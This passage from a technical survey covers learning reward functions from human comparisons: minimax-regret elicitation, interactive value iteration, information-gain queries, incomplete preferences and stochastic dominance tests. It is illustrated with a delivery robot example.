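Pareto dominance ruled out policy C for the delivery robot but could not rank A against B. Without the first entry, which is the same for every policy, their vectors are (9, 3) and (7, 5), so A takes more steps that are not bad and B takes more good ones. The learner could show the designer both policies and let her pick, choose a compromise that does reasonably well under any admissible rewards, or ask her another question. Any of these is easy with two policies, but a large problem may leave thousands of undominated policies.

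### Listing the remaining policies

Computing the whole Pareto front requires no further assumptions about the designer, who can look at what each policy does and choose one without thinking about reward gaps. But Weng notes that the front can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions, so it may be too large to compute, let alone read. Suppose a route has 20 crossings, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2¹⁹ points, and at each one the robot decides which of two objectives gets the points. Each of the more than a million policies splits the same total differently, so none dominates another.

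An ε-cover is a shorter list that comes close to everything on the front. For every vector v on the front, it contains some vector v′ such that (1 + ε)v′ is at least as high as v in every entry. With ε = 0.1, ten policies cover the million in the example, namely those that give the first objective 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11 of the points. Because reward gaps are never negative, some policy in the cover achieves at least 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the highest possible value whatever the gaps are, if the lowest reward counts as 0.

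A cover can still omit the policy the designer would like best. With ε = 0.3, B alone covers both A and B, since 1.3 × 7 is slightly more than 9. The definition also fails when entries are negative, which can happen if the vectors come from ranked trajectories. Multiplying a negative entry by 1.1 lowers it, so a policy would not cover itself.

### Minimising the greatest regret

If nobody is available to choose a policy, the learner needs a rule for choosing one. If the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, the two gaps, from bad to neutral and from neutral to good, add up to 1. A policy's regret under particular gaps is how far its value falls below that of the best policy for those gaps. The learner can choose the minimax-regret policy, which is the one whose largest regret over all admissible gaps is smallest.

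| Policy | Vector | Regret if the first gap is 1 | Regret if the second gap is 1 | Greatest regret | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | (7, 5) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A or B by a fair coin | (8, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The coin toss halves the greatest regret. An older rule, maximin, uses only the last column and chooses B. The entries of a decumulative vector never increase from left to right, so a policy's lowest value always occurs when the last gap is 1. Maximin therefore chooses the policy with the most steps at the top level, no matter how many bad steps that policy takes.

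Weng connects minimax regret to a standard method in multiobjective optimisation. The ideal point I, here (9, 5), combines the best achievable value of each objective, and usually no single policy reaches it. A policy's Chebyshev distance from the ideal point is its largest shortfall in any objective. Weng shows that the minimax-regret policy minimises this distance.

To prove it, take a policy with vector v and a rival with vector v′. Under gaps g, the rival is better by Σ gᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ). Since the gaps are not negative and add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of the differences v′ᵢ − vᵢ. It cannot exceed the largest difference, and it equals the largest difference when the gap for that entry is 1 and the others are 0. (A strict order rules out gaps of exactly 0, but they can come as close to 0 as we like.) Hence

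greatest regret of v = max over rivals and entries of (v′ᵢ − vᵢ) = max over entries of (Iᵢ − vᵢ),

because Iᵢ is the highest value any rival achieves in entry *i*. The last expression is the Chebyshev distance. Regret and distance are equal for every policy, so the same policy minimises both.

This makes the minimax-regret policy fairly easy to compute. The learner solves one ordinary decision process per objective to find the ideal point, then a single linear program to find the policy closest to it.

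The proof requires the gaps to have a fixed total, although Weng's statement requires only that each gap lie between 0 and 1. If the gaps could vary independently within that range, a policy's greatest regret could exceed its distance from the ideal point. For example, if two policies are worth (0, 0) and (1, 1), the first is at a distance of 1, but its regret is 2 when both gaps are 1. The second policy is the right choice by either measure here, but with three gaps the choice can change. For policies worth (6, 6, 1) and (4, 4, 4), the distances are 3 and 2, which favours the second, but the greatest regrets with independent gaps are 3 and 4, which favours the first. Fixing the total loses no generality for endless tasks and runs of equal length.

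The result also holds only until the designer gives her first answer. Suppose she prefers two neutral steps to one bad and one good step. The first gap is then larger than the second, so A is better than B under all the remaining rewards. A's maximum regret is now 0, although A is still a distance of 2 from the ideal point.

### Asking until the regret is small

That one question settled the choice completely, while the best compromise could only reduce the greatest regret to 1. In larger problems, the difficulty is to find such questions. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use minimax regret both to choose a policy and to decide what to ask. They do not sort steps into levels. Each state-action pair has its own unknown reward, for which the learner has a lower and an upper bound. The procedure is a loop:

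1. Find the minimax-regret policy for the rewards that are still admissible. Also find the reward function under which it loses most, and the rival policy that is best under that function.
2. If the greatest regret is acceptably low, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a state-action pair and ask whether its reward is at least *b*, the midpoint between its bounds.
4. Replace the lower bound with *b* if the answer is yes and the upper bound if it is no, then return to step 1.

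If the loop stops when the maximum regret is δ, no policy can be better than the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are.

The first step takes the most computation. With three reward levels, the admissible gaps had only two extreme cases to check, but 50 rewards that vary independently between their bounds have 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them by setting up a game against an adversary who picks the rewards. In the example with A and B, the learner could start with A, and the adversary would reply with rewards under which only good steps count, making B better by 2. The learner would then switch to B, and the adversary would reply with rewards under which neutral steps are as good as good ones, making A better by 2. The learner would then choose the coin toss, taking both replies into account. The game would end there, because no rewards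 the adversary can pick make another policy better than the coin toss by more than 1.

Finding the adversary's best reply is still slow in large problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 percent in tests, but it can underestimate the regret, so a learner that relies on it may stop too early.

Regan and Boutilier point out that the question in step 3 can be a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, like the break-even questions that define utilities. The user then doesn't have to state a number, which was the original difficulty with reward functions. They compare two rules for choosing which state-action pair to ask about. One picks the pair whose reward has the widest interval. The other multiplies each interval's width by the pair's expected discounted count under the current policy or the rival, whichever is higher, and picks the largest product. The second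 rule never selects a pair that neither policy visits, because its reward cannot affect the regret between them.

On 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions (50 unknown rewards), the second rule reduced the greatest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had usually found a nearly optimal policy within 50 questions, and needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. By the end, the intervals still had 68 percent of their original total length, compared with 16 percent under the widest-interval rule, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards did not affect the choice of policy.

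Regan and Boutilier also tried a task in which a controller divides computing resources between two servers. The task had 90 states and 10 actions, or 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which concerned only about 12 percent of the pairs. When they used maximin to choose the questions instead, the questions covered 68 percent.

### Asking while planning

Interactive value iteration, the method of Weng and Zanuttini, asks questions in the course of computing a policy. Ordinary value iteration starts by giving every state the value 0. On each pass, it works out what every action is worth, by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the states it may lead to, and gives each state the value of its best action. It stops when the values hardly change. If the rewards are unknown, these values are vectors of counts, and the learner may be unable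 to tell which action is best. It compares two vectors v and v′ in three stages:

1. If the decumulative vector of one dominates that of the other, it keeps the dominating one.
2. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to find the lowest value that (v − v′) · x can take over the admissible rewards x. If this is not negative, v is at least as good under all of them. It then does the same with v and v′ exchanged.
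3. If neither test succeeds, it asks the person which of the two collections of rewards is better. If she chooses v, it adds the constraint (v − v′) · x ≥ 0.

With three levels and the extremes fixed at 0 and 1, only the neutral reward is unknown. The answer to the question about two neutral steps splits its possible range at 0.5. The learner stops asking questions when the values stop changing.

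Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, found that the original method asks many unnecessary questions. Suppose it has to choose among B, C and A, and considers them in that order. It cannot rank B and C, so it asks the designer. If the designer prefers B, it must also ask about A and B. But A dominates C, so a learner that compared all three before asking would only need to ask about A and B.

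The first improvement is therefore to delay questions until all the actions have vectors. The second is to ask the most informative question first. To find it, the learner draws 5,000 reward functions from the admissible set and picks the question that splits them most evenly. The third is to tolerate small errors in early passes, when the values are still rough, and reduce the tolerance towards zero later. The table gives the average number of questions as each improvement is added. The random problems had 300 states, 5 actions and 10 reward levels, and the hand-washing task was to prompt a person with dementia without being too intrusive.

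| Version | Random problems | Two servers | Hand-washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 120 | 189 | 170 |
| Delayed questions | about 85 | 109 | 115 |
| Most informative question first | about 55 | 87 | 78 |
| Small early errors allowed | about 40 | 66 | 71 |

The number of questions grew much faster with the number of reward levels than with the number of states.

The server task is the same size as Regan and Boutilier's, but comparing 66 questions with 200 is unfair because interactive value iteration is given the order of the reward levels. It also has to find the best action in every state, including states that a good policy rarely visits, which Regan and Boutilier's second rule neglects. The questions also differ in difficulty. Gilbert and colleagues consider comparisons easier to answer than questions about bounds. This is plausible when the choice is between two neutral steps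 and one bad and one good step, but the vectors contain expected discounted counts, so a real question may compare 2.7 neutral and 0.4 good steps with another fractional mixture of ten levels.

Waiting longer before asking reduces the number of questions further. When Gilbert and colleagues waited for three passes, about 25 questions were enough for random problems with 50 states and 10 levels. However, the learner has to carry every undominated vector from one pass to the next, and the number of vectors can explode, as the size of the Pareto front can. Alizadeh and colleagues wait until they have candidate policies, then ask questions to narrow down the weights. Weng similarly suggests asking the person to compare members of an ε-cover.

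### When answers may be wrong

All these procedures treat every answer as final. If the designer mistakenly says that one bad and one good step are better than two neutral ones, the learner discards every neutral reward above 0.5, including the true one. Weng and colleagues warn that wrong answers can make the set of admissible rewards collapse. In interactive value iteration, the mistake may also go unnoticed. The learner asks only questions that earlier answers left open, so no later answer can contradict the wrong one.

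The remedy is to let answers change the probabilities of reward functions without ruling any out. Bıyık describes a noisy answer as updating a belief over the possible rewards, whereas a noiseless one cuts the set. Suppose every neutral reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. Choosing A then has an expected loss of 0.5 relative to the better of A and B. If the designer's answers are right four times out of five and she says two neutral steps are better, the expected loss falls to 0.2. A second, independent answer that agrees reduces it to 0.06.

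Minimax regret does not fit this approach well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every answer has some probability under every reward function, so no answer can rule out a reward function and the greatest regret never falls. The learner can instead consider only reward functions that remain plausible, or minimise the expected loss. A learner that minimises expected loss has no reason to toss a coin between A and B. Before any answers, the coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as A or B alone, and improves only the worst case.

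Weng and colleagues let their Bradley-Terry model replace the tutor when it is confident enough. To judge this, they resample her answers many times with replacement and refit the model to each sample. The spread of the fitted rewards gives a highest and a lowest plausible probability that the tutor would prefer v to v′. They consider the model confident if both probabilities are on the same side of one half. In their experiments with 5 to 25 reward levels, the learner referred at most about a fifth of its comparisons to the tutor.

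### Questions chosen for their information

Robotics researchers often choose questions directly from a belief over reward functions. Bıyık's thesis covers two criteria. Volume removal assumes that the person gives the less helpful answer, and picks the question for which even that answer removes as much probability as possible from the belief. Information gain uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: 1 for an even chance between two answers and 0 for certainty. It is defined as

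gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the reward function were known.

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the learner considers asking the person to compare a run with a copy of itself. She is equally likely to give either answer whichever function is true, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For another question, she would choose the first run with probability 0.9 under one function and 0.1 under the other, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, because either answer to either question removes half the probability. If answers contain no noise, the second term of the gain is zero, and both criteria favour the question that divides the belief most evenly, as Gilbert and colleagues' priority rule does.

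Computing the gain requires many samples from the belief, which is hard when the reward function is a neural network with thousands of parameters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) track the uncertainty in only 200 dimensions and update it after each answer, which is about five times as fast as training an ensemble of networks. They tested five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with a computer answering 60 questions on each. Information gain was the only criterion that did at least as well as random questions with all five, while disagreement between networks, the usual criterion for neural rewards, did worse than random with at least one. Some representations led to better predictions of answers than others, but the policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well with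 all of them.

This may be partly because learning more about the reward function does not always help identify the best policy, as Regan and Boutilier's leftover intervals showed. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses clinicians' comparisons of outcomes to estimate a treatment's effect. It chooses the question with the highest expected information gain about that effect, averaged over the patients of interest, rather than about the reward function. It stops after a fixed number of questions, set by how much time the clinicians have.

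According to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), a learner that asks only about its current best solution can get stuck at a local optimum. Regan and Boutilier's rule partly protects against this because it also considers the rival policy that could outperform the current one by the most.

A robot may also know in advance where its knowledge is weak. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee, keeping the cup well away from a laptop but largely neglecting its distance from people. A belief based on these demonstrations can assign high probability to wrong weights for the neglected feature, and a standard learner then has to use its first questions to correct the error. Their method keeps the belief about features that the person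 taught well, erases it for neglected ones and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. The usual information gain formula then favours questions about the neglected features. In simulations, the learned rewards scored 13 percent higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11 percent higher after ten.

Their robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and the explanation each led to better rewards, and combining them helped most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The experimenters had told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify that feature by itself.

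Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, account for answers being less reliable on some pairs than on others. People answer with little confidence when two options are nearly identical, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but also when the options are entirely dissimilar, which contradicts the model if the options differ greatly in utility. A learner that ignores this second effect may overestimate how informative a pair will be. Nadagouda and colleagues include both effects in their response model and construct each new pair to maximise the expected information, instead of searching a fixed list.

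Focusing on one feature at a time does not show how much that feature matters relative to the others. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with a single neglected feature, the explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse because the answers gave no information about the balance between that feature and the rest. One participant in the study complained of not being sure how much priority the highlighted feature should have over the other factors.

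## Preferences that leave some trajectories unranked

The methods so far mostly treat an unranked pair as a gap in the learner's knowledge that another question can fill. But sometimes the designer herself can't rank the pair. For example, one trajectory may hurt a pedestrian and another may delay a customer by an hour, and she may find neither harm worse than the other, nor the two equally bad. Her preferences are then incomplete, and asking about the pair again will not help.

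Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, but we can distinguish them by slightly improving one of the trajectories. Suppose a person cannot choose between a rushed run, which is on time with two bumps, and a careful run, which is an hour late with none. Now suppose the careful run is one minute less late. If she had thought the original runs equally good, transitivity would require her to prefer the improved run to the rushed one. If she still cannot choose, the original runs were incomparable.

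*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems generally force people to choose, which can make a fully rational person look irrational. Suppose the designer prefers the improved careful run to the original in 9 answers out of 10, but can't rank the rushed run against either, so she splits her forced answers evenly on those pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal utility, so all three runs would need the same utility, which contradicts her preference for the improved run over the original. With ten answers per pair, the best fit gives the improved run a 76 percent chance of beating the original and a 64 percent chance of beating the rushed run, compared with 90 and 50 percent in her answers. A learner would attribute the mismatch to noise, although she made no mistakes.

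### Several utilities in place of one

Economists have doubted the completeness axiom since they first used it. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as finding it "very dubious" whether the axiom was appropriate. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) rebuilds their theory without it. Aumann thought all the axioms described real people poorly, but completeness was the only one he found hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. The designer, for example, might accept a 1 percent risk of injury for a punctual delivery and refuse a 5 percent risk, without having an exact break-even point in between.

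A single utility can still respect such preferences, in the sense that whatever she prefers gets the higher number. It cannot show where her preferences stop, because numbers rank every pair. (One theorem in the 1962 paper was also false as stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.)

A set of utilities can represent preferences that leave some pairs unranked. A person considers *x* at least as good as *y* exactly when every utility in the set gives *x* at least as high a number as *y*. If two utilities rank *x* and *y* in opposite orders, the pair is unranked. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives conditions under which a vector of utilities can represent preferences that are "not too incomplete". *On the multi-utility representation of preference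 relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011) shows that the conditions are surprisingly weak unless the set has to be finite.

Comparing policies requires a version of this result for lotteries, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed in 2004. For lotteries over finitely many trajectories, a theorem of McCarthy and colleagues shows that if preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, some set of expected utilities represents them by unanimity. Dropping completeness from the four lottery conditions therefore replaces the designer's single utility with a set of utilities but leaves the rest of the theory unchanged. The set may have to be infinite. With four or more trajectories, the changes she counts as improvements can form a round cone, which finitely many utilities cannot describe because each contributes only one flat face.

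Weng's conversion also ranked policies by unanimity across a set of rewards, but that set contained the rewards the learner had not yet ruled out. Here the set describes the person's own preferences. She may have several aims that she cannot weigh against each other. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) offers another interpretation, in which she may be unsure what her tastes or attitudes to risk will be later. In that case, she might become able to rank an unranked pair over time, so a learner could reasonably ask her about it again later.

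A robot with such preferences can end up with a worse run even if it never accepts a swap for the worse. It may trade the improved careful run for the rushed one, and then the rushed one for the original careful run. It can avoid this by refusing any run worse than one it has already given up, but that requires remembering those runs.

### Turning an order into a vector

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, apply this theory to trajectories. They start from a partial preorder, a relation that is transitive and counts every trajectory as at least as good as itself, but need not rank every pair. They assume no hidden reward and no model of how people make mistakes. A vector utility *u* is compatible with the preorder if

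τ ≿ τ′ exactly when *u*(τ) is at least as high as *u*(τ′) in every entry.

Trajectories she considers equally good must then have identical vectors, and if two trajectories are incomparable, each one's vector must have a higher value than the other's in at least one entry.

Suppose the designer looks at five runs of the delivery robot. She ranks the ideal run first and the failed run last, but cannot rank the three in between.

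| Run | What happens | Utility with two entries | Utility built from chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | on time, no bumps | (4, 4) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Rushed | on time, two bumps | (3, 1) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Middling | ten minutes late, one bump | (2, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |
| Careful | an hour late, no bumps | (1, 3) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Failed | an hour late, two bumps | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Both utilities are compatible. One entry would be too few, because a single number either ranks the middle runs or makes them equal. The smallest sufficient number of entries is the order dimension, which is the least number of complete rankings that together agree on exactly her preferences. Two rankings are enough here, because one puts the middle runs in the order rushed, middling, careful, and the other reverses that order.

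Drago and colleagues prove that the order dimension always equals the smallest number of entries a compatible utility can have. Given a set of rankings that together reproduce her preferences, we can score every trajectory by its position in each ranking, and the scores form a compatible utility. Conversely, each entry of a compatible utility sorts the trajectories into a ranking, with other entries breaking any ties, and together these rankings reproduce her preferences. A compatible utility therefore can't have fewer entries than the order dimension, which is the smallest possible number of such rankings.

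Some preferences need more than two entries. Suppose the robot serves three customers, and the designer prefers one run to another only if it serves everyone the other run serves and somebody else besides. She cannot rank serving only customer 1 against serving customers 2 and 3, so some ranking has to put "only 1" above "2 and 3". Could the same ranking put "only 2" above "1 and 3"? It would have to run

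only 1 > 2 and 3 > only 2 > 1 and 3 > only 1,

which is circular. Each customer therefore needs a separate ranking, and the same argument gives *n* entries for *n* customers.

Finding the smallest number of entries is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many in scheduling and route planning. Researchers generally believe that no such method exists. The problem is this hard because the number of entries in a smallest compatible utility equals the order dimension, which was already known to be NP-hard to compute. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a result within a factor of *n*^0.99 of the minimum for *n* trajectories.

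Drago and colleagues therefore settle for a utility that may have too many entries:

1. Find the smallest number of chains that together include every trajectory. A chain is a set in which the person can rank every pair.
2. For each chain, build a complete ranking that keeps all her preferences and puts the chain's members above everything she cannot rank them against.
3. Score the trajectories by position in each ranking, and put the scores together in a vector.

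If two trajectories are incomparable, the ranking for each one's chain puts that trajectory above the other, so the vector correctly leaves the pair unranked. The procedure takes polynomial time in the number of trajectories.

The number of chains equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable trajectories. In the example, this set contains the three middle runs. One chain goes from ideal through rushed to failed, and the middling and careful runs each form their own chain, which gives the last column of the table. The result is correct but has one entry more than necessary. For a thousand trajectories with no preferences among them, the procedure produces a thousand entries, although two would be enough, one for any ranking and one for its reverse.

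The entries also need not correspond to anything the designer cares about, even though the two here look like scores for punctuality and safety. The middle orders (middling, rushed, careful) and (careful, rushed, middling) reproduce her preferences equally well, and the second cannot come from any fixed trade-off between minutes and bumps. This is because if two bumps are worse than an hour's delay, one bump is worse than half an hour, but ranking rushed above middling makes one bump less bad than ten minutes. An engineer who wants objectives that people can discuss has to get them from something other than the preference order.

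### Comparing policies when only an order is known

A compatible utility assigns numbers to trajectories, and policies can be compared by their average utility. But many utilities are compatible, and they can rank the same policies differently. Drago and colleagues show this with four completely ranked trajectories and two policies that produce them with different probabilities.

| Trajectory, best first | First policy | Second policy | First, cumulative | Second, cumulative |
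|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ranking fits utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which make the first policy better, by 2.9 to 2.7. It also fits utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, which make the second policy better, by 8.1 to 7.7.

Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another only if it has the higher expected utility under every compatible utility. There are infinitely many utilities to check, but if the ranking is complete, it is enough to compare running totals of each policy's probabilities, added from the best trajectory down. One policy weakly dominates another if its running total is never lower, and strictly dominates it if the total is also higher at some point. In the table, the first policy has the higher total after one and two trajectories but the lower total after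 three, so neither policy dominates. If the first policy produced the third trajectory with probability 0.2 and the worst with 0.1, the totals after three trajectories would be equal and it would dominate.

This is the decumulative comparison from Weng's conversion, with whole trajectories in place of steps. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the gaps in utility between neighbouring trajectories, starting at the top. As before, summation by parts multiplies each running total by the gap just below it, so the first policy's advantage is 0.1g₁ + 0.2g₂ − 0.1g₃. This is 0.2 when the gaps are 1, 1 and 1, and −0.4 when they are 1, 1 and 7. Runs of different lengths caused problems when the learner counted steps, but they don't here, because the probabilities of each policy's trajectories add up to 1, so the lowest utility cancels.

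If the order is partial, the policy has to pass the same test for every complete ranking that is consistent with the person's preferences. The five delivery runs have six such rankings, but 20 mutually incomparable trajectories have about 2.4 quintillion. Drago and colleagues had no polynomial-time test for this case and conjectured that the problem is hard.

An efficient test does exist, in the literature on stochastic dominance, which compares probability distributions over ordered outcomes. Call a set of trajectories an upper set if, for every member, it also contains everything the person prefers to that member. The top part of any permitted ranking is an upper set, and every upper set is the top part of some permitted ranking. So a policy passes all the tests exactly when it is at least as likely as its rival to land in each upper set. Schollmeyer, Jansen and Augustin (2017), in *Detecting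 stochastic dominance for poset-valued random variables*, check precisely this condition with one linear program. It gives each trajectory a mark between 0 and 1, never a lower mark to a preferred trajectory, and maximises

Σ mark × (rival's probability − policy's probability).

A maximum of 0 means the policy weakly dominates its rival. Allowing fractional marks does not change the maximum, because any permitted marking is a weighted average of markings that give 1 to an upper set and 0 to the rest. For *k* trajectories, the program has *k* marks and at most about *k*²/4 + *k* constraints, so the conjecture is false for any order that someone can write out in full.

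Here are three policies for the delivery robot, with the probability of each run:

| Run | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Rushed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

E dominates F. *First-order Dominance* (Martin Range and Østerdal, 2019) describes an equivalent condition, under which one distribution dominates another if moving probability from better to worse outcomes turns the first into the second. Moving 0.2 from E's ideal runs, half to rushed runs and half to failed ones, produces F. Checking whether such moves exist is a network-flow problem, which takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of outcomes. If two graded criteria such as lateness and bumps define the order, the paper's algorithm needs only time proportional to the number of combinations of grades.

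G also has more ideal runs than F and fewer failed ones, but it does not dominate F. Ideal and rushed runs together form an upper set, and G produces one of them 30 percent of the time, against 40 percent for F. A designer who cared almost only about punctuality would prefer F. G's extra middling runs don't compensate for this, because she never said that a middling run is as good as a rushed one.

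Dominance is so demanding that it will leave most pairs of policies unranked in any realistic task. Drago and colleagues suggest weaker notions, such as ones that consider only some of the compatible utilities. Asking the designer about lotteries would be a principled way to choose those utilities. If she prefers a guaranteed middling run to a coin toss between a rushed run and a careful one, every utility inconsistent with that preference is eliminated. If her answers satisfy independence and continuity, the lottery theorems guarantee that the remaining utilities represent all the preferences between policies that she is willing to state.

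One can also measure how nearly one policy dominates another. *Partial Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport* (2024) pairs the outcomes of two distributions as favourably as possible to the first, then takes the probability that the first outcome is at least as good as the second. This probability is 0.9 for G over F (1 minus the 0.1 by which G falls short on its worst upper set) and 0.6 for F over G. The measure needs no numbers from the designer, but like the rules that count wins, it does not account for how much worse G's outcome may be in the remaining tenth of pairs.

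### The closest Markov reward

Neither a compatible utility nor a dominance test gives a robot a reward for each step, and many utilities do not split into such rewards. Drago and colleagues look for the reward that comes closest, and they choose the utility at the same time. For a complete ranking they solve

minimise ‖*u* − B*r*‖² over the utilities *u* and the rewards *r*,

with the best trajectory at 1, the worst at 0, and every trajectory at least ε above the next one down. The matrix B has a row for each trajectory and a column for each combination of time step, state and action, with a 1 wherever the trajectory contains that combination. B*r* is then the list of returns. Rewards may differ between time steps, and there is no discounting. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers can handle the problem. For a partial order, the program fits one utility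 and one reward to each of the *m* complete rankings and adds up the squared errors. The minimum is η*.

For each *u*, ordinary least squares finds the best *r*, so the solver only has to search over utilities. Drago and colleagues write this solution with the inverse of BᵀB and state that the inverse exists if the data include all trajectories. Even then, it does not exist for any task with more than one step, because adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second changes no return. A pseudo-inverse can be used instead. It picks one of the equally good solutions, all of which give the same fitted returns.

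The robot that turns left or right at each of two crossings shows what the program does. Let the designer rank its routes left-right, right-left, left-left, right-right, so that the routes with one turn each way come first. Under any reward, the first two returns have the same sum as the last two. With ε = 0.1, these are two of the program's optimal solutions:

| Route | Utility, first solution | Return, first solution | Utility, second solution | Return, second solution |
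|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 1 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| Right-left | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Left-left | 0.3 | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Right-right | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

In both cases, every return differs from its utility by 0.275, so η* is 4 × 0.275², or about 0.30. But a robot trained on the first reward takes the designer's favourite route, while a robot trained on the second turns left twice, which she ranked third. The designer therefore cannot tell from the size of the residual which route the robot will take.

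What it does give is a bound on the loss. Take any policy on the Pareto front of the utility *u*. The front of the fitted reward contains a policy whose shortfalls, added up over all *m* objectives, come to at most

2√(*m*η*).

In this sum, gains on one objective do not offset losses on another. A similar bound holds with the utility and the fitted returns exchanged. The proof uses the fact that replacing utilities with fitted returns changes a policy's expected score on any objective by at most the largest error for a single trajectory. This error can count twice, once for each policy.

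At the crossings, *m* is 1 and the bound is 1.1, which is useless because utilities only run from 0 to 1. The largest single error gives a better bound of 2 × 0.275 = 0.55, close to the second solution's actual loss of 0.5. The difference matters more in larger problems because η* adds up squared errors over all trajectories. An error of 0.01 on each of 10,000 trajectories makes η* equal to 1 and the published bound equal to 2, although with one objective no policy can lose more than 0.02. Someone who uses the method should look at the largest error as well as the total.

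A residual of zero means some reward ranks the trajectories exactly as the person does. A small positive residual is harder to interpret, because the program may push utilities close together to reduce the error. If the four routes were in the middle of a long ranking, their utilities could lie only ε apart, and the squared error would fall to 4ε² even though the reward still ranked them incorrectly. Comparing the residual with ε is safer, because errors cannot reverse any two trajectories if √(2η*) is less than ε.

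A large residual suggests that the reward needs more information, such as a record of earlier turns in the state, but it may also come from the rankings that the chain procedure happened to choose. In the delivery example, a penalty per minute and a penalty per bump can reproduce the punctuality and safety rankings exactly. No such penalties can reproduce the third ranking from the chains, which put careful first, rushed second and middling last. It would make sense to try a different set of rankings before adding memory to the state.

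Among the utilities that respect the ranking, the program selects those that are easiest to split into rewards. The bound compares the trained policy with the best policy for those utilities. The designer may have different views on how much better one run is than another, so where outcomes depend on chance, she could prefer a different policy even when the fit is perfect (η* = 0).

### What the method needs to start with

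All these results take the person's order over trajectories as given and free of mistakes. If the designer accidentally ranks the failed run above the ideal one, that single wrong answer creates a cycle in her preferences, and no compatible utility exists. Preferences that really are cyclic need different methods.

The order also has to cover an impractical number of trajectories. With only five possible combinations of state and action at each step, there can be nearly 10 million trajectories of 10 steps and nearly 100 trillion of 20 steps. The chain procedure, the dominance test and the quadratic program are efficient relative to the number of trajectories, but for most tasks nobody could list them all, let alone rank them.

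Drago and colleagues leave open how to learn the order from a sample of answers and how much accuracy is lost when the sample covers only part of the order. In 2026, Drago and colleagues took up the learning problem with a model that lets a person answer "incomparable".

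## Learning weights and objectives from comparisons

How much a learner can infer about a person's objectives from a sample of answers depends on the questions it asks. For example, the delivery robot's owner gives different information when she says that one run was better overall, that it was safer, or that she cannot rank the two.

| What the person says | What the engineer needs beforehand | What the answers can determine |
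|---|---|---|
| Which option is better overall | Numeric rewards for every objective | The weights |
| Which option is better on each objective | A name for every objective | One reward per objective, but no weights |
| Which option is better under stated weights | Weights that the person can interpret | Rewards for all objectives on a common scale |
| Which option is better overall, when rewards and weights are both unknown | Nothing more | One combined reward |
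| Which option is better, or that they are equal, or that they are incomparable | The number of objectives | The combined reward and part of the conflict behind it |

### When only the weights are missing

The easiest case is a task whose objectives already have numeric rewards. The owner can count punctual deliveries and trips without a bump, but she doesn't know how to weigh them. Let V(A) and V(B) be the vector values of two policies. If she judges policies by a weighted sum with weights *w*, the Bradley-Terry model gives

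P(A beats B) = logistic(*w* · (V(A) − V(B))).

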